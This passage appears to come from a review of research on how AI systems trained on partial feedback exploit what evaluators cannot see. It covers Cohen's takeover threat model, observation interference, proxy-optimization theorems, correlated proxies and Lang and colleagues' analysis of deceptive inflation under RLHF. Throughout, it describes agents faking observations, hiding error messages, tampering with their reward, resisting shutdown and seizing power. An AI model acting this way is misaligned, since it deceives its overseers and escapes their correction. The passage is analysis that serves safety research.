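The first four lead the agent to test the explanations and favour the camera, and the last two make that disastrous. People would shut down an agent they caught holding paper in front of a camera, so a farsighted agent would first make sure they couldn't. After that, it could always make its reward a little safer. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its chance of lasting maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Guarding the camera against asteroids and people could use all the energy the agent can get, leaving none to grow food.

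The third assumption is the easiest to challenge, and Cohen accepts that it fails for a chess program, because "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that reports who won. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has most of what it needs for the camera explanation. One of the interviewers suggests holding up the paper during training and telling the agent to ignore those rewards. Cohen replies that "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" would still fit the evidence. Each exception makes the camera explanation more complicated, though, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make it too complicated for the agent to consider.

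Designers can build agents for which the other assumptions fail. Cohen has constructed an agent that doesn't satisfy the assumption about rational testing. An agent that cares about only its next few rewards would sacrifice relatively more by running tests and would have little time to gain power. Using other AI agents as guards may not help. If they also maximize reward, the more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

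Cohen doubts that the argument works for agents too weak to take over, because people would switch them off if they did anything that looked bad. This seems to overlook faked observations that nobody notices, like the vault's picture. An agent that can fool its evaluator undetected doesn't need to control the world. The last two assumptions are necessary for catastrophe, but feedback can go wrong without them.

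The list depends on the assumption that trained agents pursue reward. Turner, who views rewards as reinforcing parts of a system, challenged this assumption in a 2022 essay on the website TurnTrout. Turner argued that rewarding a robot for picking up trash may make it good at finding trash without making it care about reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation.

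Human evolution seems to support Turner, since it selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their goal. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and is shaped only by what actually happens. Training algorithms can also learn from imagined situations.

Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022, partly because language models already understand the idea of reward before reinforcement learning begins. But a later TurnTrout post still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. The post cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested whether Claude would rewrite its reward function, though, and a system may be more likely to fake an observation. According to *Satisfied, Not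 Solving* (2026), most research on such exploits looks at cases where they earn the most reward, so it tests whether agents find them.

### An assistant that hides things to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps may still need to withhold information. Interference with what people see is therefore not always a sign of bad goals.

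In a partially observable assistance game, a person and an assistant each see part of the world, take actions and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on what really happens and on the person's goals, which only the person knows at the start. An action by the assistant interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the payoff but given the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second by discarding or scrambling parts of the first, without knowing the state of the world, but couldn't produce the first from the second in this way.

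An assistant can have reason to be open when it shares the payoff of the person it helps. Suppose the assistant installs some software, which works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, gaining 1 if the software works and losing 2 if it doesn't, or do nothing and get 0. Without an installation log, the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the person does nothing. With a log, the person runs the experiment only when the software works, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The assistant therefore does best by turning logging on, even though the log may reveal a failure. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF can instead reward hiding error messages.

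Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for such an assistant to interfere. One is to pass on information that only the assistant has. For example, a person wants to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which ones won't work with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove those versions from the list, so that any version the person picks will work.

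This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything it knows without any downside. In either case, there is at least one best pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes. Real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to matter in practice.

Someone who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions will work, because any missing version is unavailable or incompatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as single actions, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids it at the policy level. The definition can also cover inaction, as when an assistant doesn't try a door it knows is locked and so withholds the information that a visible attempt would have given.

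The assistant may also interfere with what the person sees to learn what they want. Suppose someone has a strong preference between computers built around graphics chips and ones built around ordinary processors, and a weak preference between processor brands. If both computers on offer use ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the preferred brand. The assistant can make one look like a graphics computer, see which the person picks, and use the answer when it schedules later jobs. This is closer to outright fakery than shortening a list. The person could signal the preference through an agreed code, but people who simply choose what looks best won't do that. If both sides can communicate freely, there is an optimal solution that doesn't use this trick.

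Finally, withholding information can help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, so the person expects that option to be worth 4. If the person follows the sigmoid formula from earlier with β = 1, the summary yields 4σ(4), or about 3.93, on average. The manual yields the average of σ(1) and 7σ(7), or about 3.86, because the person often errs when the options differ by only 1. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary. Sharing private information wouldn't remove this incentive, because neither side has any here, but the incentive would disappear if the person chose perfectly rationally.

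Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality visible to the person and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding helped, until hiding removed too much of what the person could see. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left the person no real choice even though the assistant fully shared the person's goals.

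Interference therefore doesn't prove that a system has bad goals. It is more suspicious if the system could easily have shared its information, or if it had no relevant information that the person lacked. Even that isn't conclusive, since the theorems guarantee only that some best policy avoids interference, and other best policies may interfere harmlessly. Faking the picture of the vault after the diamond has been stolen is much harder to excuse, because it doesn't bring the diamond back and it stops the evaluator from calling the police.

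Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what is happening. Interference makes that person less certain without giving them false beliefs. People who rate AI systems during training rarely know the policy that well, and each round of training can change it.

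## Changes to the world that nobody observes

When the system protecting the vault injures a guard off camera, the camera still correctly shows the diamond on its stand. The injury is an unobserved alteration, meaning a change in the state that leaves the evaluator's observation the same. An evaluator who suspects a fake image can inspect the camera or open the vault, and either check could expose a picture taped to the lens. Neither check would reveal the injury, because the image is accurate.

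A system can do this kind of harm without misleading anyone about the task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a robot that has learned to move boxes across an empty room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot will ignore it, because the reward depends only on boxes. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) quotes a larger example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it develops a catalyst that restores the oceans' pH. Every pH reading would be accurate, but the reaction would also use up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

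Breaking the vase earns the robot nothing, except perhaps a shorter route, but training can still push a system towards unseen harm when resources are scarce. If something good that the evaluator doesn't see takes up time, money or space, the system can raise its score by moving those resources into something the evaluator does see.

### Two goods and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint limits which combinations are possible. A robot receives a proxy reward that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually, and its reward eventually approaches the highest value the constraint allows. The person knows nothing else about how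 the robot will behave.

Suppose two attributes, x and y, can't add up to more than 10. The true value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less the more of it there already is, and running out of either is disastrous. The robot's score is x alone.

| x (the score) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

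At the start, six units of the budget are unused. If the robot puts them all into x, the true value doubles. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and every further increase in x lowers the true value. Between x = 8 and x = 9.9, the score rises by less than a quarter, while the true value drops to about zero. From there, each tenfold cut in y lowers the true value by roughly another 2.3, without limit.

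Now suppose a developer stops the robot several times before x reaches 8 and pays for a full audit of both attributes each time. The score and the true value will have risen together at every audit. The audits are accurate, and the feedback has been good so far. But they cover only the period when the robot could use spare resources for the improvement, so the developer can't tell from them what happens when those resources run out. The developer would learn more by checking how much of the budget is left.

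Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content platform. The platform's designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. When the robot's score covers only revenue and engagement quality, the true value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

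### When the loss has no limit

If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking a little more from that attribute. The person may still end up better off. If y couldn't fall below 1, the robot would finish at x = 9 with a true value of 2.20, up from 1.39 at the start. In this example, the person gains overall as long as y can't fall below about 0.42.

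Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. Its condition is that, for every level of true value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when fully optimizing any incomplete proxy would bring true value down to any given level or lower, if any one of the omitted attributes had a low enough minimum. The proxy must be continuous and rise with each attribute it covers.

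The proof that the condition leads to ruin is short. Among the possible states worth at least the chosen level u, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of these states is compact. Moving some resources from the omitted attribute to a scored one raises that score, so the resulting state must be worth less than u. A robot whose score gets close enough to the maximum must therefore also be in a state worth less than u. This holds for any starting point and any method of optimization.

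The two-good example meets the condition if you measure each good by its logarithm, so that both attributes can fall without limit. The condition would fail if the true value were x + y. Moving a unit from y to x would then leave the total value unchanged, and a robot that maximized x would do no harm. The damage in the example comes from diminishing returns, because each extra unit of x is worth less than the unit of y it replaces.

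How much an omission matters depends on how bad things are when the omitted good reaches its minimum. If none of the platform's four attributes can go below zero, the best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Scoring only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1, which is a serious but bounded loss. Losing the oxygen in the atmosphere is much closer to the logarithmic example. The theorem also assumes that all the goods compete for a common limit, so it gives no reason to expect the loss of a good that uses nothing the robot needs.

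### Remedies that need a full view

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, given further assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns, some restrictions on the robot make an incomplete score safe. One such restriction is that the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The person can then score the robot by the true value with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting levels, and every gain in the score also raises the true value. In the example, y stays at 2, x rises to 8, and the robot stops there.

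Another approach is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of a good that the score omits, for a tiny gain in the score, before the person can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The approach works if the robot changes the world slowly enough and takes from omitted goods only what it needs to raise scored ones. The person should then score the goods that would add the most true value for a little more of the shared resource.

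At x = 8 and y = 2, for example, y is worth about four times as much as x at the margin, so the person changes the score from x to y. The robot then moves resources back to y until both goods equal 5, where they are equally valuable at the margin and the true value reaches its maximum of 3.22. With more than two goods, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly scoring the goods that are most and least valuable at the margin, while the robot holds the others constant.

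But the person in this model sees the whole state before each revision. If y were hidden, they wouldn't know when to change the score, and they couldn't check whether the robot had left y alone. Knowing the constraint can partly make up for this. Someone who sees that x is 8 and knows that all 10 units are in use can work out that y is 2, but few real constraints are so well understood. These remedies therefore help an evaluator with an incomplete score more than one who sees only part of the state.

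### Paying workers for part of the job

Wang and Huang build on economic research into a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect things the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

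In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can pay only for measured results. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, the employer can measure the first exactly, and the best arrangement includes some of both. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

α = B₁ − kB₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and k is 0.5, the best rate of incentive pay is 1, only a third of what the measured work is worth. If k is 0.75, the best rate is zero. Measurement errors usually weaken the case for incentive pay further, because they expose workers to risk that the employer must compensate them for.

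A fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all the effort into speed, and the job is worthless without some care. With a fixed wage, the builder can divide the time as the homeowner wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why contracts for home renovation rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive.

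Employers can also redesign jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the first can have strong incentives without neglecting other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the general lesson to a self-driving car, which is fairly easy to reward for arriving quickly but harder to reward for accommodating other drivers. The best reward for speed may therefore be weaker than if speed were all that mattered.

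### Where AI training differs from employment

A smaller bonus changes what a worker does because the worker has other reasons to act, as when a teacher's interest in the students outweighs a small bonus for test scores. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A constant reward, the closest equivalent of a fixed wage, gives training nothing to select for. Developers who want weak incentives have to create them in other ways, such as giving the system other goals to weigh against the score, penalizing drift from the starting model or stopping training early.

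Workers also bring an understanding of what the job involves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would still understand it to forbid knocking over the vase, because courts and customs fill gaps in contracts. A robot trained from scratch to move boxes hasn't learned any of this, but a language model has learned a great deal about such customs from human writing, so the comparison with employees may fit it better. The comparison will keep fitting only if later training on partial scores doesn't weaken whatever care the model started with.

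Carlier and Davidson point out that most economic models of employment assume that the employer knows every action open to the worker. The people who ask for the ocean catalyst, however, don't know that it will consume oxygen. Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively for models in which the employer is the more limited reasoner, and found only two papers. They conclude that existing results are of little use for understanding accidents caused by very capable AI systems.

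The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that real employers are also unaware of many things, and that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. His reply is persuasive about the basic mechanism. The homeowner knows what the builder might neglect and still can't pay for it. An employer who doesn't know what the measured work displaces is worse off, because they can't estimate k and so can't tell how weak to make the incentive.

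### When seen and unseen goods go together

One objection is that what people measure usually correlates with what they care about, which is why they choose it as a proxy. For example, a teacher whose students do well in tests is often good at encouraging curiosity too. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy, by definition, to correlate with the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour called the base policy.

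One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a road full of human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, in which the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars were trained to maximize average speed, they learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restriction made the true reward worse.

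Laidlaw and colleagues prove how strong a correlation has to be to guarantee an improvement. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let g be the rise in the proxy reward, in standard deviations under that policy. The true reward is certain to improve if

g > √((1 − r²)χ²),

where χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Suppose r is 0.8. If the new policy spends all its time in cases that made up half of the base policy's experience, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1 and a rise of more than 0.6 is enough. If those cases made up only 1% of that experience, χ² is 99 and the rise must be about ten times as large.

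In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the exact worst case for a given correlation. This worst case changes from a loss to a gain at the same threshold, so the correlation alone can't support a more generous guarantee. They also note that the correlation gives no information about cases that the base policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so data on ordinary driving contained almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

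*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the outcomes with the highest scores, treating each score as the true value plus an error that is independent of it. If extreme errors are rare enough and the true value has no ceiling, selecting for ever higher scores also brings ever higher true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and the true value is not, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the outcomes that earn them are no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this useless kind of optimization from a worse kind, in which pushing the score higher reduces the true value, and proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which one occurs.

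Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chatbots and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too. But they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, the forms of dependence they study don't change the kind of effect that occurs. A shared budget can be more damaging. In the earlier example, if you pick possible combinations of x and y at random, neither the true value nor the error has a heavy tail. Yet as x approaches 10, y must approach zero, so the highest scores go with the worst outcomes.

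The link between seen and unseen goods is most likely to last when the same work produces both. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. An evaluator who scores only one of these qualities will still get some of the other, but less than is ideal unless the two are perfectly linked. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, k is then negative, because measured work makes unmeasured work easier. With the earlier values and k = −0.5, the best rate of pay is 5, above the measured work's own value of 3.

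The link between speed and short commutes was weaker. They went together while cars drove normally, but blocking a ramp raised the average speed without shortening the average commute. A developer who relies on such a link therefore needs to know whether the system could produce the visible result without the unseen benefit. Past behaviour is limited evidence about this, because a more capable system may find ways to do this that nobody has tried.

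## How beliefs about the unseen decide what gets rewarded

People who know they see only part of what happened usually guess at the rest. In the vault example, the rewards for seeing a diamond and for not seeing one could be any two numbers, but a real evaluator's numbers would depend on what they think lies behind each image. If they think tricks with pictures are rare, they will reward the sight of a diamond more than if they think such tricks are common. Lang and colleagues work out what training rewards when evaluators guess this way.

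### From guesses to rewards

Their model adds the evaluator's belief to the standard account of comparisons. Let s be a whole sequence of states and o the sequence of observations the evaluator receives. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. For each o, these probabilities must add up to 1, but they can come from good or bad reasoning.

The evaluator values what they saw at the average return of everything that might lie behind it, weighted by belief:

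V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all s.

Suppose the camera shows a diamond all night. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the diamond is safe (a return of 1) and gives 10% to a picture (a return of 0), V is 0.9. Choices then follow the same sigmoid formula as before, with V in place of the true return:

P(o over o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))).

Ordinary RLHF ignores beliefs and treats each choice as a comparison of what actually happened. With unlimited comparisons, it can invert the sigmoid as it would under full observation, but the differences it recovers are differences in V. The return it learns for a sequence s is therefore, up to a constant,

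G_obs(s) = V(O(s)),

where O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. This is the observed return, or how good events look. Training on it favours the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs. The evaluator wanted the policy with the highest average true return, J.

The proof requires that a given state always produce the same observation. If observations were partly random, each choice probability would be an average of several sigmoids, and inverting that average would not give the average value. The learner must also be free to assign any return to any sequence, rather than having to add up rewards for single states. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

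### Two ways to look better

If events look better than they are, the evaluator makes an overestimation error, E⁺ = G_obs − G. If they look worse, the evaluator makes an underestimation error, E⁻ = G − G_obs. Whichever error doesn't apply is zero. Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors over everything a policy might lead to.

A system trained to look good can make evaluators overestimate its work more or underestimate it less. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both with childhood chores. A child who wants to go out and play can sweep the dirt under the couch, making the house look cleaner than it is. Or the child can clean properly but keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice. This takes longer and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television.

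The formal definitions compare a policy with the one that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the best policy's and it also looks better on average.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the best policy's and its true value is also lower.

Correcting an evaluator's low opinion is normally a good thing. It counts as overjustification only when true value is lost along the way.

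Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If training produces a policy that looks as good as any policy can, when a different policy is truly best but looks worse, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence of events, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy π gives

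Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The right-hand side is the evaluation error from the vault example, which is larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is truly worse. The left-hand side must be larger too, so overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. If overestimation has gone up, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation has gone down, the policy shows overjustification, because it is also truly worse.

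The theorem describes how a trained policy must go wrong if it does, but gives no reason to expect that it will. It applies widely because its proof uses only one fact about RLHF, that training maximizes how good things look. Emmons suspects that the same trade-off arises in any process that does this.

Training can also settle on the wrong action even when that action doesn't look better than it is. Suppose a system can choose between actions worth 10, −100, 5 and 0. The evaluator can't distinguish the action worth 10 from the one worth −100, or the one worth 5 from the one worth 0, and considers the two actions in each pair equally likely. The best action then looks worth −45, so training avoids it. The actions worth 5 and 0 both look worth 2.5. If the one worth 0 occasionally goes wrong and leads to the −100 outcome, training settles on the action worth 5, which is better than it looks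 but still worse than the action worth 10. Lang and colleagues describe this case without the numbers, along with a system that gives up true value to hide bad luck it didn't cause.

### When hiding an error pays

The paper's central example is an AI agent that installs software while its user sees only a log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics chip, which always works and is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 to this value, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, since the user may dislike having failures concealed.

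Successes appear in the log either way. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the user's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The silent log then looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A failure that the agent reports openly looks worth exactly what it is worth, −4. Hiding therefore pays when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

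h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, the threshold is about 83%. A user who believes that four out of five silent logs come from runs with a failure would still reward the agent for hiding errors, because a one-in-five chance that nothing went wrong looks better to them than a certain failure. If r is 20, the user stops rewarding hiding once they believe that the chance of a failure behind a silent log is more than 20%.

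The table shows how the agent's options compare when CUDA installs successfully half the time and r is 1.

| After the drivers | True value | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training picks the agent that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates that agent by 1.5 on average but judges the open agent correctly. At 90% suspicion, training picks the open agent, which is in fact the best one.

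More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, because trying CUDA is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three. But at 90% suspicion, the user thinks an agent that stops is probably hiding something, and so values stopping at −4.4 and trying CUDA openly at −2.5. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts a bad installation openly to prove that it isn't attempting one in secret.

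No level of suspicion fixes this version of the task. Training picks the agent that hides errors if suspicion is below the threshold, and the agent that tries openly if it is above. It never picks the agent that stops, because trying CUDA and hiding any failures produces the same silent log as stopping at worst, and a visible success at best.

### When proof costs too much

In Lang and colleagues' other example, the agent installs the programming language Python, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. By default, the log shows only failures. The agent can also ask for a verbose log that shows success, but the user dislikes reading it, which lowers the value of a success by r.

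When the log mentions only Python, the agent may have installed NumPy quietly or not tried at all. Let t be the user's trust, meaning the probability they give to a quiet success. The silent log looks worth 1 + 5t. If p is the chance that NumPy installs successfully, the verbose option both looks and is worth p(6 − r). Training therefore favours skipping NumPy when

t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

and verbose logging when t is lower. If p is one half and r is 1, the threshold is 30%.

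| After Python | True value | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install NumPy, default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent gives a distrustful user proof of success that the user would rather not read. If the user is trusting, the agent skips the job and lets the user assume that it succeeded. Using the default log is actually best, but it never earns the highest reward, however much the user trusts the agent, because a success that produces no message looks the same as skipping the job and a failure looks worse.

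Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that overjustification is the downside of worrying about deception. Emmons agreed that it can be seen this way and doesn't regard it as a new danger. At 10% trust the loss is modest here, at 0.5 out of 3. Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, in which people give something up to demonstrate qualities they really have. Emmons noted that here the user bears the loss from the signal, while the agent receives the reward.

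### Trained agents in simulation

Lang and colleagues tested the thresholds with a simulated evaluator. They took the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of event sequences, fitted a reward for each state to those probabilities, and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. CUDA and NumPy each had a 50% chance of installing successfully. The experiments varied the penalty r and how suspicious or trusting the evaluator was.

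In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula in all but four settings, where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted it would skip NumPy.

The way the simulation learned rewards may explain the mismatches. The theory lets the learner assign any return to any sequence, but the simulated learner had to calculate each return by adding up rewards for single states. Such rewards can reproduce the observed returns exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example, because installing Python would have to add 1 + 5t to a run that then stops but only 1 to a run in which NumPy then fails. The learned rewards can therefore only approximate the observed returns in the NumPy example, which can move the point at which the agent switches.

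These simulations check the algebra under more realistic learning. They use only a handful of states and an evaluator who follows the formula perfectly, so they give no evidence of how often language models learn to hide errors from real people. A later section covers that question.

### Accurate beliefs can still reward hiding

Emmons told AXRP that these problems would disappear if evaluators always judged correctly how good the outcome was. But even evaluators who are neither gullible nor paranoid can misjudge it, because they can reason perfectly about their evidence and still have too little of it. In one of his examples, a robot washes dishes in a room without a camera, and it may bring out a porcelain plate to get credit, at the risk of dropping it.

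In the CUDA example, training can reward hiding errors even when the user is right on average. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time, r is 1, and the agent currently stops after the drivers in a third of its runs and tries CUDA with errors hidden in the rest. Hidden failures then also make up a third of the runs, so half of the silent logs hide a failure. A user who suspects a hidden failure with 50% probability is exactly right, and their average estimate of the agent, 2.33, equals its true value. Yet training still pushes the agent to try CUDA with errors hidden in every run, because 50% is below the 83% threshold.

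Once the agent always hides errors, every silent log conceals a failure. If the user realized this, the agent would earn more reward by showing errors. But an agent that always tries CUDA and shows its errors never produces a silent log, so the user gets no further evidence for the suspicion that keeps the agent from hiding them. If the suspicion fades, hiding errors earns more reward again. Filan raised this problem of finding beliefs that fit the agent they produce, and Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered letting evaluators choose their beliefs strategically. A user could decide to stay 90% suspicious whatever the evidence. That would work when CUDA succeeds half the time, but at a 10% success rate it would lead to the pointless installations described above.

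### Whether to call it deception

Lang and colleagues take their notion of deception from *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and others that defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Lang and colleagues use higher overestimation to represent the false beliefs and a higher J_obs to represent the other aim. The survey applies the term even to chatbots that agree with users regardless of accuracy.

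This definition doesn't require the system to intend to mislead anyone, or even to represent what the evaluator believes. Emmons told AXRP that leaving out the system's mental processes was deliberate. He counts it as deception if a system learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs and earn it more reward. By contrast, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* bases its formal definition on the philosophical literature, and Lang and colleagues describe that line of work as adding intention.

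Filan objected that a policy could then count as deceptive merely because the human reasons badly. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator door, which for some reason convinces its owner that the whole house is clean. Emmons replied that the definition makes most sense for policies that come out of training. The robot would seem deceptive if it kept opening the door because that earned a thumbs-up, but not if it just happened to open it.

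Whether a policy counts as deceptive also depends on which policy it is compared with. A robot that does nothing teaches its owner less than one that reads the phone book aloud, but few people would call its inaction deception. Lang and colleagues avoid that label by counting only errors about the return and comparing each policy with the truly best one. They considered letting users of the definition choose the comparison policy, but Emmons said that this changed the definition's meaning too easily. The theorem's proof works for any comparison policy that is truly better and looks worse, but not for an arbitrary one.

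In the CUDA example, "deception" seems a fair word even without intention, because discarding error messages does nothing for the agent except hide the errors from the user. The word fits the NumPy example less well, because at 90% trust the agent simply stops and the user assumes that it did more. The same act also meets the definition of overjustification, although the agent has justified nothing, because skipping NumPy lowers true value while removing the user's slight underestimate of the best policy (0.25 on average). The labels are therefore a rough guide to what a system is doing, and the user's estimation errors are more informative. Someone who searches such a system for a plan to deceive may find nothing, because it can deceive without intending to.

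### What the model leaves out

The model has one evaluator with fixed goals and a fixed way of forming beliefs. Real developers pool feedback from many people, who may disagree about what a silent log means. In the CUDA example with r = 1, a user with 50% suspicion rewards hiding and one with 90% suspicion rewards openness, so the outcome depends on how training combines their choices. The model also assumes that evaluators calculate expected returns exactly and, optimistically, that their errors follow the sigmoid formula.

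In Lang and colleagues' model, observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the system does. This leaves out cases like their example of an AI system that manages your money and tells you your assets are growing when they aren't, though the model could often cover such cases if the state included the system's latest message. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model also counts value only during the interaction. If a user relies on software that was never installed, much of the harm may come later.

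The examples differ from real tasks most in how simple the evaluator's beliefs are. The user in the CUDA example weighs only two explanations for a silent log, but nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer, let alone of the world. Li and colleagues object that methods requiring researchers to specify evaluators' beliefs by hand don't carry over to open-ended agent tasks.

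In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, such as how correct a piece of work is. An evaluator's score then depends on how strongly they believe each feature is present and how much they value it. This version also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone may read every line of a long, faulty mathematical proof and still believe it is correct. Training will then reward the proof for the same reason that it rewards a silent log.

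## Whether training produces systems that exploit what evaluators cannot see

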